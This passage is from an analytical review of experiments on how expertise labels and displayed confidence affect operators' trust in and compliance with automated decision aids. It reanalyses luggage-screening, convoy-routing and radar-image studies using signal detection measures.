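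Under the perfect automation schema, operators penalize an expert aid's errors more heavily. In the same example, suppose the operator with the expert aid counts each of its errors as more than one, while the operator with the novice aid counts each error once. The table gives both operators' beliefs after 200 trials.

| Weight of each expert error | Expert, 90% reliable | Novice, 90% reliable | Expert, 70% reliable | Novice, 70% reliable |
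|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 87% | 72% | 69% |
| 1.25 | 88% | 87% | 67% | 69% |
| 2 | 83% | 87% | 56% | 69% |

With a weight of 1.25, the example produces the pattern that Madhavan and Wiegmann found. The expert aid looks better than the novice aid at 90% reliability and worse at 70%. At 70%, the estimates cross after about 117 trials, so the expert aid keeps its advantage through the first half of the task. With a weight of 2, the expert aid looks worse even at 90% reliability, which is not what they found.

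The exact weights depend on the invented starting beliefs, but the result for the 90% aid counts against a strong version of the schema, in which people expect perfection and give up on anything less. An aid that is right 90% of the time still makes about 20 errors in 200 trials, which should have been enough to make participants give up on it. Yet they still thought the 90% expert was more reliable than the 90% novice. A high but imperfect expectation, with a modest extra penalty for falling short of it, fits the results better.

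Learning alone can produce a reversal, but only under less natural assumptions. Suppose people expect the novice aid to be right 75% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen 100 trials, and the expert aid to be right 90% of the time, but only as firmly as if they had seen 10. After 200 trials with an aid that is right 70% of the time, they would believe that the expert is right 71.0% of the time and the novice 71.7%. People would have to believe the unflattering description much more firmly than the flattering one, and the resulting difference would be too small for most experiments to detect.

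Practice is no better an explanation of the reversal, because participants with the expert aid and those with the novice aid had the same amount of it. People may have needed less help as they became more skilled at screening, and Lee and Moray found in later work that people's use of automation depended on the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in manual control. But growing confidence should have lowered compliance in both groups. Confidence would have had to grow faster with the expert aid to produce a reversal.

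The comparison with human advisers is better evidence for the schema. Madhavan found that people lost more trust in an automated expert than in a human expert with the same record. If they were only disappointed that an expert turned out to be ordinary, the two losses should have been equal. Higher initial expectations of automation would not explain the difference through simple learning either, because they would leave the automated expert slightly more trusted than the human one. People seem to have judged the machine's errors more harshly than the person's.

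Trust ratings fit this account less well. According to Madhavan, participants always trusted automated advisers more than human ones, even though they followed the errant automated expert less. If the schema works by destroying trust, the ratings should have fallen along with compliance. Perhaps participants thought the automated aid was more trustworthy in general but had learned when to overrule it, or perhaps a questionnaire about overall trust was too coarse to detect any loss of trust at 70% reliability. Spain reports that participants trusted expert aids more than novice aids but doesn't give separate figures for the two levels of reliability, so it is unclear whether people still trusted the 70% expert more when they had begun to comply with it less.

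The schema also does not seem to apply to every kind of advice. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* first tested it on a complex categorisation task in a field that had recently introduced AI, and it did not hold. The researchers then used a task more like the one in which others had originally found it. In luggage screening, a visual detection task, the operator can compare the aid's advice with the picture and with feedback, but in less clear-cut tasks people may not recognise an error.

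It is also unclear which aid's influence changed. The expert aid may have lost influence because people were disappointed by it, or the novice aid may have gained influence because it did better than they expected, for example by being right 70% of the time when they expected 60%. Either change would produce the same crossing. Showing that the expert label had backfired would require compliance with the expert aid to end below compliance with an equally reliable unlabelled aid.

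For now, the reversal is only a possible result of an expert label. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss called for more research on whether high expectations make an expert system's errors more harmful. In Spain's larger radar experiment, by contrast, the expert aid's advantage lasted.

### A human and an automated adviser who disagree

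Each participant in the luggage experiment had one adviser, but operators sometimes have two that disagree. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) gives the example of a 2002 mid-air collision between a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. The planes' automated systems told one pilot to climb and the other to descend, but the pilot told to climb followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend.

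Researchers have studied such conflicts with a task called Convoy Leader, in which participants choose a route for a military convoy through a hostile city. In the 2016 version, 126 students saw a map with three possible routes, the sites of past roadside bombs and areas of insurgent activity. The map served as the automated adviser and implicitly favoured the route with the fewest bomb sites and the least enemy territory beside it. In a 30-second video, a human intelligence officer recommended a different route, and neither adviser recommended the third.

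Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019), in *Who's the real expert here?*, added expertise labels to a similar task. Following Madhavan and Wiegmann, they varied how expert the human and the automated adviser seemed by changing their written descriptions. They measured trust and which adviser people followed. In one version of the experiment, 200 people each made eight decisions, and the advisers disagreed on two of them.

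Participants generally trusted the human adviser more, even when the automated adviser seemed similar to an expert. They trusted the automated adviser more only when it was described as having far greater expertise than the human. Where each adviser could have only high or low expertise, this means an automated expert and a human novice.

Trust also strongly predicted which adviser people relied on, whereas Patton and Wickens found a low average correlation between trust and reliance across studies. The task may partly explain the difference. When two advisers disagree, following one usually means rejecting the other, so even a small preference can decide the choice.

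The preference for the human is the opposite of Madhavan's finding that trust was always higher in automation. Differences between the tasks could explain this. In luggage screening, people judged a long series of images and could learn how accurate the adviser was. They had much less chance to learn this in eight convoy decisions, so each adviser's reputation counted for more. The convoy experiment is therefore better evidence of a label's initial effect than of how well that effect survives errors.

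In the 2016 task, a person on video stated and explained a recommendation, while participants had to infer one from the map. If the 2019 experiment kept this arrangement, participants could also have preferred the human partly because they preferred spoken advice to a map. In a fairer comparison, both advisers would give the same recommendation in the same format, and only their names and descriptions would differ.

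Earlier results from the convoy task also conflict on when people favour the human. In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) had 40 people choose routes at low, moderate and high risk. Participants followed the human less in the riskier decisions, although they reported no difference in their intentions to rely on the human or the automation. In the 2016 experiment by Pearson and colleagues, people who perceived more risk reported more trust in the human, and those with a higher workload reported less trust in the automation. The studies may have measured different things, because Lyons and Stokes varied how dangerous the routes were and recorded choices, while Pearson and colleagues related people's own sense of risk to their trust ratings. Neither study included expertise labels.

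In other tasks, people defer much more to the machine. Amiot and colleagues gave 48 people twenty questions on wilderness survival. An experimenter helped them by message, presented as either a chatbot or a human researcher. On some questions, the assistant contradicted whatever answer the participant gave, then let them change it. Participants deferred to the chatbot 64% of the time and to the human 31%. They also argued more with the human, giving reasons for their answers in 75 messages, compared with 4 to the chatbot.

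The chatbot replied in about 2 seconds and the human in about 12, and their wording differed slightly, so this experiment also did not isolate the effect of the name. But the chatbot was more persuasive than a researcher even without an expert label. Logg and colleagues cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which people imagining themselves as patients were more likely to follow a doctor's recommendation for an operation than a computer's. How expert a description must make an automated aid sound before people prefer it to a human therefore probably depends on the task, and the convoy experiment measured this for only one task.

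## The first radar-image experiment

The advisers in the luggage and convoy experiments gave no confidence level with their advice. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter argued that operators who know only an aid's overall reliability struggle to decide whether to follow it in a given case. They tested pilots on simulated flights in icing conditions. According to Spain, pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence in its diagnosis stalled less often than pilots whose aid had a fixed accuracy of 70%.

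Spain and Bliss displayed an aid's confidence along with a label calling the aid an expert or a novice, to see whether operators would take "75%" more seriously from an expert. They tested 41 undergraduates at Old Dominion University and also varied image quality.

### The task

The images imitated synthetic aperture radar. This technique combines a series of readings from a short antenna to simulate a much longer one, which gives a more detailed picture, according to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* Each image contained ten objects scattered at random. In Spain's dissertation, these included helicopters, trees and trucks as well as the soldiers, tanks and Humvees. A student had one second to check whether any of the ten was an enemy facing left.

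The advice appeared only after the image had vanished, so students could use it to reinterpret what they had seen but not to look again at a particular spot. The message gave the aid's confidence as a number on a bar, which was red and three-quarters full at 75%, orange and half full at 50%, and yellow and a quarter full at 25%. These figures were accurate, with targets present on 75%, 50% and 25% of the trials with those messages. Targets were also present on 50% of the trials without advice.

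The two aids had the same names as in Spain's dissertation, but the experimenters also called the novice one obsolete. They told students that the confidence figure reflected how well the image data matched a template in the aid's database. A student who had read that the aid was obsolete could reasonably conclude that its 75% was less reliable than it seemed. Students could learn that the two aids' figures were equally reliable only from the feedback after each answer.

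Each student used one aid throughout. They completed 96 trials with clear images and 96 with poor ones, with a short break in between. Some started with the clear images and others with the poor ones. Each set of 96 had 24 trials at each confidence level and 24 without advice. The whole experiment took about an hour.

Spain's dissertation gives details of the task that the shorter paper omits. Before starting, students had to answer questions about the aid correctly, including whether it was an expert or a novice, so they almost certainly noticed the label. The poor images had twice as much random pixel noise as the clear ones. Everyone started with 100 points and gained or lost one with each answer. In a pilot test, people averaged 116 points on the clear images and 106 on the poor ones, so even the clear images must have been hard.

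### The effects of confidence and the label

Spain and Bliss counted every "present" answer as compliance because the aid always indicated that a target could be present. This count includes false alarms, so increases in compliance and false alarms are not independent findings. The researchers counted "present" answers as compliance even on trials without advice.

The displayed confidence had by far the largest effect. On clear images, students answered "present" on 18.4 of the 24 trials at 75% confidence, 12.5 at 50% and 8.2 at 25%. Their false alarm rates were 63%, 40% and 26%, compared with 36% without advice. The label made no significant difference to either measure on these images, but Spain and Bliss do not give separate figures for the expert and novice groups, so the size of any small difference is unknown.

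Displayed confidence does not always have so much influence. In an experiment on choosing a prescription drug plan, reported in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012), people trusted the aid no differently and performed no better with a confidence display than without one, although Price cites Spain and Bliss as evidence that such displays help people use automation appropriately. Students in the radar task may have followed the number so closely because they had only their memory of a noisy image to compare it with.

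On poor images, the label did make a difference.

| Displayed confidence | "Present" answers out of 24, expert aid | "Present" answers out of 24, novice aid | False alarms, expert aid | False alarms, novice aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20.3 | 17.8 | 87% | 74% |
| 50% | 15.7 | 12.8 | 68% | 58% |
| 25% | 9.0 | 10.1 | not reported | not reported |

The difference in false alarms was statistically significant at 50% confidence (p = .01) but not at 75% (p = .09). At 25%, the label had no significant effect on either measure.

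The novice group's false alarm rate of 58% at 50% confidence is probably a misprint. Spain and Bliss also give 58% as the rate for all students, which is impossible if the two groups' rates were 68% and 58%. With the printed standard deviations and two groups of about equal size, a gap of ten points would produce an F statistic of about 2.4, which is not significant, but the paper reports 7.81. That value would need a gap of about 18 points, and so a novice rate of about 50%. Most likely, the average for all students was printed in place of the novice rate. The compliance counts at 50% confidence also imply a smaller F than the paper reports, about 4.7 instead of 6.91, but both values are significant.

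The students with the expert aid followed its confidence figure more closely. When the figure rose from 25% to 75%, they answered "present" on 11.4 more trials, compared with 7.7 more for those with the novice aid. This would be expected if people believed the expert's figures more, including the low ones. A message of 25% works much like "absent" advice, so an operator who trusts the source should say "present" less often. At 25%, the expert group said "present" slightly less often than the novice group, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

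The result at 50% is harder to explain this way. Half of the images contained a target, so a figure of 50% gave students almost no information, whoever it came from. Yet the gap in compliance was at least as large at 50% as at 75%. Perhaps students reacted to the message that a target could be present, and gave it more weight when it came from an expert, but made little use of the number.

Spain and Bliss do not report how often each group answered "present" without advice. If the expert group did so more often, part of the gap at 50% and 75% would reflect a general readiness to report targets. The lack of a similar gap at 25% is evidence against this.

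### Hits and sensitivity

Spain and Bliss also do not report hit rates, d' or c, but their other figures are enough to calculate the hit rates. At 75% confidence, 18 of the 24 images contained a target and 6 did not. On poor images, the expert group answered "present" 20.3 times. False alarms on 87% of the 6 target-free images account for 5.2 of those answers, so the other 15.1 must be hits, a hit rate of 84%. The same calculation for the novice group gives 74%. The expert label therefore accompanied a hit rate about ten percentage points higher and a false-alarm rate thirteen points higher.

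The calculation for the trials without advice uses the overall compliance averages, which the paper reports inconsistently. It states that compliance was always higher on poor images, but gives averages of 12.75 for poor images and 14.17 for clear ones. The statement is correct, and the two averages are swapped. If 14.17 were the average for clear images, students would have answered "present" on 17.6 of the 24 clear trials without advice. Only 4.3 of those answers were false alarms, so more than 13 would have to be hits, but there were only 12 targets.

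With the averages exchanged, the approximate rates for all students are as follows.

| Displayed confidence | Hits, clear images | False alarms, clear images | Hits, poor images | False alarms, poor images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 81% | 63% | 79% | 81% |
| 50% | 64% | 40% | 61% | 58% |
| 25% | 59% | 26% | 36% | 41% |
| No advice | 63% | 36% | 58% | 57% |

On poor images, students answered "present" about as often when there was no target as when there was one. As a group, they could barely tell the two kinds of image apart (d' was close to zero). The criterion, c, differed between the labels. At 75% confidence, it was about −1.06 with the expert aid and −0.65 with the novice aid. At 50%, it was about −0.40 and −0.09, respectively. (The likely misprint hardly affects the last figure, because any answers that were not false alarms must have been hits.) These values come from group averages,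 so they may differ somewhat from the average of the students' individual criteria.

The students had almost no information of their own to neglect on these images, and three in four of the images marked 75% did contain a target. This weakens Spain and Bliss's comparison of the extra false alarms to automation bias, in which people use an automated cue as a substitute for processing the information themselves.

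It also means that the "clear" images were clear only by comparison. Without advice, students' d' on them was about 0.7, lower than in any of the experiments with coloured dots. Spain and Bliss compared hard images with nearly impossible ones, so their results do not show what a label does when targets are easy to see. It is also unclear why the label had no detectable effect at a d' of 0.7, since an ideal operator who believed the expert aid more should already have shown a considerable difference there.

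Professional analysts can see much more in a radar image than students can, but their criterion also shifts with an aid's reliability. In *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 expert analysts of such images. When the aid was more reliable, the analysts had more hits and more false alarms. Setter and colleagues varied the aid's actual reliability, not its description, so whether a label alone would shift professionals' criterion remains open.

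### How strong the evidence is

Spain and Bliss conclude that the label influenced compliance only when image quality was low. A significant effect on poor images and a non-significant one on clear images would not be enough to support this, because the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant (Gelman, 2005). *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles that found this mistaken inference in about half of those whose design called for comparing two effects.

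Spain and Bliss ran the appropriate test for whether the joint effect of label and confidence differs between clear and poor images, a three-way interaction between label, confidence and image quality. The interaction was significant for compliance (p < .05) but only marginal for false alarms (p = .07), though they went on to analyse false alarms separately for clear and poor images. The evidence that poor images strengthen the label's effect is therefore reasonable for "present" answers in general and weaker for false alarms. With all the conditions combined, the paper reports no significant effect of the label on either measure.

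The false alarm rates at 75% confidence are particularly imprecise because each student saw only six target-free images of each quality at that level. The gap between 87% and 74% is less than one extra false alarm per student. Assuming groups of equal size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 percentage point fewer false alarms with the expert aid to 27 points more. This is compatible with either no effect or a very large one, and it is not evidence that the label matters more at 50% confidence than at 75%.

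The abstract emphasises greater compliance with the highly confident expert aid, but this finding is also borderline. The paper gives its p-value as .05, but the reported F of 3.84 corresponds to about .057, which just misses the threshold the authors had set. The difference at 50% confidence is better supported. Old Dominion University's news report, *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009), says that participants were more likely to confirm targets falsely identified by the expert system, but does not mention that the difference appeared only on poor images.

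The paper's title refers to "trust behaviors", but the paper contains no trust ratings, so students may have followed the expert aid more without reporting more trust in it. The paper also averages the answers over each session of 96 trials, so it would not show whether the label's influence faded with feedback, as it did in the luggage experiment. Spain's dissertation, with 115 students, covers both trust and changes over time.

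## The larger radar-image experiment

Spain's dissertation uses nearly the same task as Spain and Bliss and adds a group of students who worked without an aid. Of the 115 students, Spain excluded nine who always answered "present" or always answered "absent". That left 40 with the expert aid, 40 with the novice aid and 26 with none.

Excluding the nine students could have hidden a little of the label's effect. The aid always indicated that a target could be present, so a student who answered "present" every time might have been following it blindly. If more of these students had the expert aid than the novice one, removing them would have made the two groups look more alike. Spain does not say which group each of the nine was in.

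Both experiments took place at Old Dominion University, and neither Spain nor Spain and Bliss say whether the 41 students in the shorter paper are among the 115. Agreement between the results therefore does not count as an independent replication.

After Spain rewrote the passage on technology, ten new readers compared the two descriptions, and every part scored at least 4 out of 5 for comparability. A weakness of the trust ratings is that students could probably guess what the experimenter was looking for. They had read in the recruitment notice that the study was about how "automation credibility" affects trust and performance, and in the quiz before the task they had to confirm that their aid was an expert or a novice. A student who had just confirmed "novice" might have given the aid a low rating to be consistent. The answers about targets are less open to this problem because they won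 or lost points.

### The label's effects on trust and on answers

The label made a difference on almost every measure.

| Measure | Expert aid | Novice aid | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the task (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 3.64 | .001 |
| Trust in the diagnosis on each trial (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 2.50 | .003 |
| Trust after each set of trials (1 to 7) | 3.31 | 2.84 | .026 |
| Students' estimate of the aid's reliability | 57% | 50% | .06 |
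| "Present" answers on trials with advice | 58% | 52% | .013 |
| False alarms | 51% | 45% | .016 |
| Criterion c | −0.17 | −0.03 | .02 |

The gap in trust before the task mostly shows that students had read the description, which called the aid's dependability either excellent or below standard. The questionnaire then asked whether the aid was likely to be dependable. The later ratings, in which students still trusted the expert aid more, are more informative because students had by then seen the aid at work.

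The label therefore raised both average trust and average compliance. Spain does not report whether the students who trusted the aid most also complied most.

The last three rows of the table summarize largely the same answers in different ways, so they amount to one finding. Its direction is fairly certain, but its size is not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in false alarms runs from about 1 to 11 percentage points, and the interval for the difference in c from about 0.02 to 0.26.

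It is hard to tell which group judged the aid's reliability more accurately. Half of the images with a message contained a target. A student who took every message as a claim that a target was present would have found the aid right 50% of the time, which is what the novice group estimated. A student who also counted a 25% message as correct when there was no target would have found it right 67% of the time. The expert group's estimate was between these two figures.

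It is unclear whether the label changed the effect of the advice or made students readier to report targets in general. The figures for false alarms and c include the trials without advice. If the label worked only through the advice, the expert group's extra false alarms should have disappeared on those trials. Spain tested whether the label's effect on false alarms depended on which of four messages the aid gave, including "no advice", and found no significant evidence that it did. Spain nevertheless writes in the discussion that the extra false alarms came when the expert aid's confidence was high or moderate. Spain and Bliss reported that pattern, but the analysis in the dissertation does not support it. Students who believed they were working with a prestigious system may have reported more targets even when it gave no advice.

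Comparison with the unaided group does not settle this. The experiment had no group using an unlabelled aid, so it is also unclear whether the expert label made students more liberal, the novice label made them more conservative, or both.

### The label compared with displayed confidence and image quality

The expert or novice label shifted the criterion, c, by 0.14. The displayed confidence shifted it by 0.80, from 0.26 at 25% confidence to −0.54 at 75%. Image quality shifted it by 0.17, from −0.01 on clear images to −0.18 on poor ones. Calling the aid an expert instead of a novice therefore had about the same effect on the criterion as raising the displayed confidence by eight to ten percentage points.

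Spain also reports each effect as a partial eta squared, the share of the variation that an effect accounts for once the other effects are set aside. It is .07 for the label, .26 for image quality and .61 for the linear trend across confidence levels. These figures exaggerate how much weaker the label's effect was. Every student saw both kinds of image and all the confidence levels, so stable differences between students add unexplained variation only to the comparison between labels. The shifts in c are a better guide, although they too depend on the range of conditions Spain chose. A display that varied only between 45% and 55% would presumably have had a much smaller effect.

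The label's effect was small in practice. Each student saw 96 images without a target, so a difference of six percentage points amounts to about six extra false alarms in an hour of work. The label made no significant difference to students' scores, which averaged 127 points on clear images and 109 on poor ones. If each set of trials restarted at 100 points, those scores correspond to 64% and 55% correct answers.

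### Did the aid help at all?

Students with an aid had an average d' of 0.29, and those without one had 0.31. Spain concludes that the aid did not improve detection and suggests that the additional false alarms at high confidence may be one reason.

However, the comparison probably could not have shown a benefit. Spain reports d' separately for each confidence level, and the average for the aided students is consistent with averaging these values. Every image within a level comes with the same message, so a message of "75%" cannot help a student decide which of the 24 images marked 75% contain a target. The messages are useful because targets are more common among images marked 75% than among those marked 25%, and averaging the separate d' values discards this information.

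The other averages in the dissertation allow a rough estimate that keeps this information. Over all trials with advice, students had a hit rate of about 66% and a false alarm rate of about 44%, which gives a d' of roughly 0.5. They answered correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 56% for an unaided student with a d' of 0.31 and no bias. The aid therefore probably helped a little, even though students became no better at seeing targets in the images.

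Displayed confidence has brought little benefit in other settings too. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions? (2025)* describes earlier work in which showing people a model's confidence helped them calibrate their trust but did not by itself improve the decisions they made with it.

### The label and image quality

Spain predicted that students would comply more with a highly confident expert aid than with a highly confident novice one, especially on poor images. The three-way interaction between label, confidence and image quality was significant for "present" answers (p = .026). It was also significant for c (p = .036), but that was one of many tests that Spain ran without a specific prediction.

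Only the expert group's response to the confidence figure depended significantly on image quality.

| Displayed confidence | c on clear images, expert aid | c on poor images, expert aid |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | −0.49 | −0.75 |
| 50% | −0.02 | −0.35 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.21 |

When the image was poor, students with the expert aid became much more willing to answer "present" at 75% and 50% confidence, but not at 25%. The novice group showed no significant pattern like this.

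These tests compare the expert group's answers on poor images with its answers on clear ones. They do not show how the expert and novice groups differed on each kind of image, which would be the most useful comparison. The dissertation's table of averages should show this, but its entries for poor images contradict the text. In the table, the expert group was conservative at 75% confidence (c = 0.26) and strongly liberal at 25%. Reversing the order of the columns would correct the direction but not reproduce the values in the text. The text is more trustworthy here because its averages for "present" answers agree with the significance tests reported beside them.

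Image quality did not significantly change the label's effect on trust or false alarms. For false alarms, one possible reason is a ceiling like the one in the worked example, where the operator with the expert aid already answered "present" to nearly everything on the worst images. This may have happened at 75% confidence, where the expert group answered "present" on 82% of poor images. It doesn't explain the result well at 50% confidence, where the figure was 64%, leaving plenty of room for more false alarms.

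The false alarm rate was also a coarse measure. Spain's analyses divide the trials into three "sessions", although the procedure describes only two, one for each image quality. Since the analyses cross session with image quality, Spain probably split each set of 96 trials into three blocks of 32. Each block would then contain only two target-free images at 75% confidence, so a student's false alarm rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The criterion, c, uses more of the data because it also includes hits. In any case, a significant interaction for c and a non-significant one for false alarms do not show that the interaction differed between the two measures.

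The two radar experiments agree better on the interaction than on the label's overall effect.

| | Spain and Bliss | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Students with an aid | 41 | 80 |
| Label's overall effect on "present" answers | not significant | 6 points, p = .013 |
| Label's overall effect on false alarms | not significant | 6 points, p = .016 |
| Label × confidence × image quality, "present" answers | p < .05 | p = .026 |
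| Label × confidence × image quality, false alarms | p = .07 | not significant |
| "Present" answers, expert aid, poor images, 75% confidence | 85% | 82% |
| The same at 50% confidence | 66% | 64% |
| The same at 25% confidence | 37% | 41% |

Sample size may explain the difference in the overall effect. If the label's true effect were as large as in the dissertation, an experiment with 41 students would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting it. The smaller experiment is therefore weak evidence that the label has no effect on clear images.

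### A shortcut under uncertainty?

Spain explains the interaction with the elaboration likelihood model. On this account, students looking at poor images took the peripheral route and used the aid's reputation to reduce their uncertainty. But the signal detection analysis predicts the same pattern without assuming that students took a shortcut. Distinguishing the two explanations would require evidence that students with the expert aid gave the poor images less thought. Viewing time can't show this, because every image disappeared after one second. Students' ratings of their confidence in each decision might have helped, but Spain does not report them.

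The trust ratings do not support the shortcut account very well. The label's effect on trust did not grow significantly when the image was poor, and students trusted the aid slightly less on poor images (2.63) than on clear ones (2.78), although they answered "present" more often on the poor ones. If they were turning to the aid for help on poor images, perhaps they did so because they had no better option, not because they trusted it more.

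The results at 25% confidence are hard to explain on either account. A low figure should count for more when it comes from an expert, so the expert group should have answered "present" less often than the novice group. On clear images, it did so more often, on 37% of these trials compared with 30%. (Spain elsewhere gives the expert figure as 41%, which seems to be the figure for poor images.) There is no direct test of the difference between the groups. The expert label may have added more weight to the words "a target could be present" than to the number beside them, as it may have in Spain and Bliss's result at 50% confidence.

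### What students made of the confidence figure

The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment seem to have used displayed confidence well. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid based on a neural network. Half of them saw the aid's confidence change, on a display that, according to Price, covered the current encounter and the previous four. These pilots stalled less than the others, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. According to Spain, the others tended to follow the aid too often.

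McGuirl and Sarter took this as evidence of better-calibrated trust, but they inferred trust from the pilots' behaviour. Spain asked students directly about their trust, and their answers did not match their behaviour.

| Displayed confidence | Trust in the diagnosis (1 to 5) | "Present" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.49 | 36% |
| 50% | 2.57 | 54% |
| 75% | 3.07 | 75% |

"Present" answers rose by half between 25% and 50% confidence, while trust hardly changed. Many students wrote afterwards that they had relied on the aid only at 75%, because they thought it was wrong at the lower levels. Spain concludes that they judged by analogy, taking the figure as a sign of how capable the aid was, when they should have read it as the probability of a target. On this view, they failed to see that a 25% message was accurate, since a quarter of those images contained a target.

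But students did use the 25% messages. Their average c was −0.01 without advice and 0.26 after a 25% message, so they correctly took the message as a reason to say "absent".

A simpler explanation for the mismatch could be the wording of the trust question. Students read that a target could be present, with 25% confidence, and then had to say whether they trusted "the system's diagnosis". A student who understood the message would doubt that there was a target, and so might well have answered "not at all". Changes over time fit this reading, since students came to use the message better but rated it lower. On clear images, "present" answers at 25% confidence fell from 36% in the first block to 28% in the second, close to the true share of targets, while trust fell from 2.65 in the first block to 2.47 in the third. Spain acknowledges that the single question may not have measured trust in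 the individual diagnosis, and suggests that a display could instead announce 75% confidence that no target is present, although people often misread negative statements.

Price raises a different objection to Spain and Bliss that applies equally to the dissertation. The displayed confidence always matched the share of images with a target, and students received feedback after each answer, so they could have learned how often each message came with a target without taking the number itself seriously. The images alone did not produce the pattern, because Spain's unaided group saw the same mix of images and answered "present" about half the time throughout. But these students saw no messages, so they could not have learned how often each one came with a target.

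Price separated displayed confidence from accuracy in the experiment on prescription drug plans. In one condition, the aid was right 67% of the time whatever confidence it displayed, but people trusted it less when it displayed 25%. Something about those trials other than the displayed number may have lowered trust, because people who saw no number also gave lower trust ratings on the trials assigned to 25% than on those assigned to 50%.

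More recent work suggests that people can learn to interpret a confidence figure even when it is misleading. In *Learning to Trust (2026)*, participants became more accurate over the trials whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident, or less accurate when it was more confident. In the accompanying model, they improve by adjusting their baseline trust and how strongly they respond to changes in confidence. An expertise label could affect either. In Spain and Bliss's data on poor images, the expert group responded more strongly to changes in the figure, while the dissertation's false alarm rates look more like the result of higher baseline trust, because the expert group reported more targets whatever the message.

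### Why the expert aid kept its advantage

Based on the perfect automation schema, Spain expected trust and compliance to fall faster for the expert aid than for the novice aid. Trust and "present" answers declined over the experiment, and false alarms fell from 52% to 48% to 45% across the three blocks. But the predicted interactions between label, confidence and time were not significant, and the expert aid kept its advantage on average, whereas in the luggage-screening experiment that advantage had faded and apparently reversed.

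The number of trials does not explain the difference, since there were 192 here and 200 in the luggage task. Spain suggests that the type of advice does. The luggage aid gave a plain verdict, whereas the radar aid displayed a level of confidence, and students may have judged its errors less severely because of that warning. This explanation can be taken further, because a single message that gives only a probability can hardly be wrong. To detect inaccuracy, a student would have to keep a tally over many trials, and the tally would show that the aid's figures were correct. The expert aid therefore never clearly failed, which makes the experiment a weak test of how people react when an expert does.

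Task difficulty may also have helped preserve trust in the expert aid. Spain notes that people lose more trust when an aid errs on something they find easy. On clear images, the share of "present" answers at 75% confidence fell from 74% in the first block to 63% in the last, perhaps because students could see that some of those images contained no target. On poor images, the change over time did not depend significantly on the confidence level.

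Part of the expert's advantage does seem to have faded, though. On the questionnaires, the gap in trust between the two groups shrank from 1.18 points before the task to 0.47 afterwards, as trust in the expert aid fell by about 1.5 points and trust in the novice aid by 0.8. This comparison is rough because the wording changed between the questionnaires, and Spain scored the first using only its favourable statements without saying whether the same was true of the second. Still, the gap narrowed without reversing, as we would expect from ordinary learning.

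The analysis over time could easily have missed a gradual change of this kind. If each block covered a third of the trials at one image quality, the first block combined a student's first 32 trials with trials 97 to 128, when the student already had plenty of experience with the aid. Averaging them would partly hide an advantage that faded over the first hundred trials.

Spain also reports that the label's effect on "present" answers changed over time differently for clear and poor images (p = .020), but does not follow this up. The expert's advantage could have faded on clear images, where students could check the aid against what they had seen, and persisted on poor ones, but the reported test is equally compatible with the reverse. The analysis of trust lists the same F value, p-value and effect size for another interaction, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

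## Were the extra false alarms mistakes?

Spain lists the extra false alarms among the "incurred costs" of the expert label. But students who reported more targets also found more of them, and they gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. Under that scoring, the expert label probably raised students' scores when the aid displayed 75%, made almost no difference at 50%, and lowered them slightly at 25%.

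### One kind of advice

Compliance as Spain and Bliss measured it, the share of "present" answers, is an average of the hit rate and the false alarm rate, weighted by the base rate. At 75% confidence, it is

compliance = 0.75 × H + 0.25 × F

If d' stays the same, H and F rise and fall together, so a label that raises compliance must also raise false alarms.

A better measure of compliance would be how far the advice moves students from the criterion they use without it. Across all aided students, the advice lowered c by 0.53 at 75% confidence. Spain does not report this shift separately for the expert and novice aids.

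The aid never gave "absent" advice, which left reliance untested and affects whether the extra false alarms should count as mistakes. Someone who trusts an expert should also be readier to answer "absent" when the expert finds nothing, which would prevent some false alarms. The 25% message came closest to "absent" advice, since three in four of the images shown with it had no target, but the researchers counted an "absent" answer after it as a failure to comply. A student who made perfect use of that message would therefore have looked like one who ignored the aid.

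### Displayed confidence and the base rate

The displayed confidence matched the share of images with a target, so some of the false alarms at 75% confidence came from people sensibly reporting targets more readily when targets were more common.

The unaided students answered "present" at a steady rate, and Spain concluded from this that the displayed confidence, not the base rate, had influenced the aided students. But the unaided students saw no messages, so they could not tell which images came from the batch with more targets and could not respond to changes in the base rate.

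A useful comparison group would have seen a coloured bar before each answer, with no number and no mention of a detection system. If these students had learned from feedback that red meant "probably a target" and shifted their criterion just as far, the aid's stated confidence would have had no additional effect. Spain's students could have learned this way too. The written instructions described 75% as "considerable evidence" of a target, 50% as "variable evidence" and 25% as "little evidence", but did not explain that three in four images marked 75% would contain one. In the discussion, Spain suggests that students may have used the base rate to calibrate their trust and compliance, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion from the unaided group.

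This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the expert and novice labels, because both groups saw the same messages with the same base rates. But the base rate still matters when judging which group answered better.

### Matching and maximising

Spain judged the students against "optimal compliance", defined as answering "present" at a rate equal to the displayed confidence, such as on 75% of the images marked 75%. By this standard, students with the expert aid complied too much on poor images marked 75% or 50%. Students with the novice aid complied too little on clear images marked 75%, answering "present" on 68% of them.

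This standard is wrong. Suppose a student cannot tell which images contain a target (d' = 0), and 75% of them do. A student who always answers "present" is right on 75% of the images, while one who answers "present" at random on 75% of them is right on only 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 from hits plus 0.25 × 0.25 from correct rejections).

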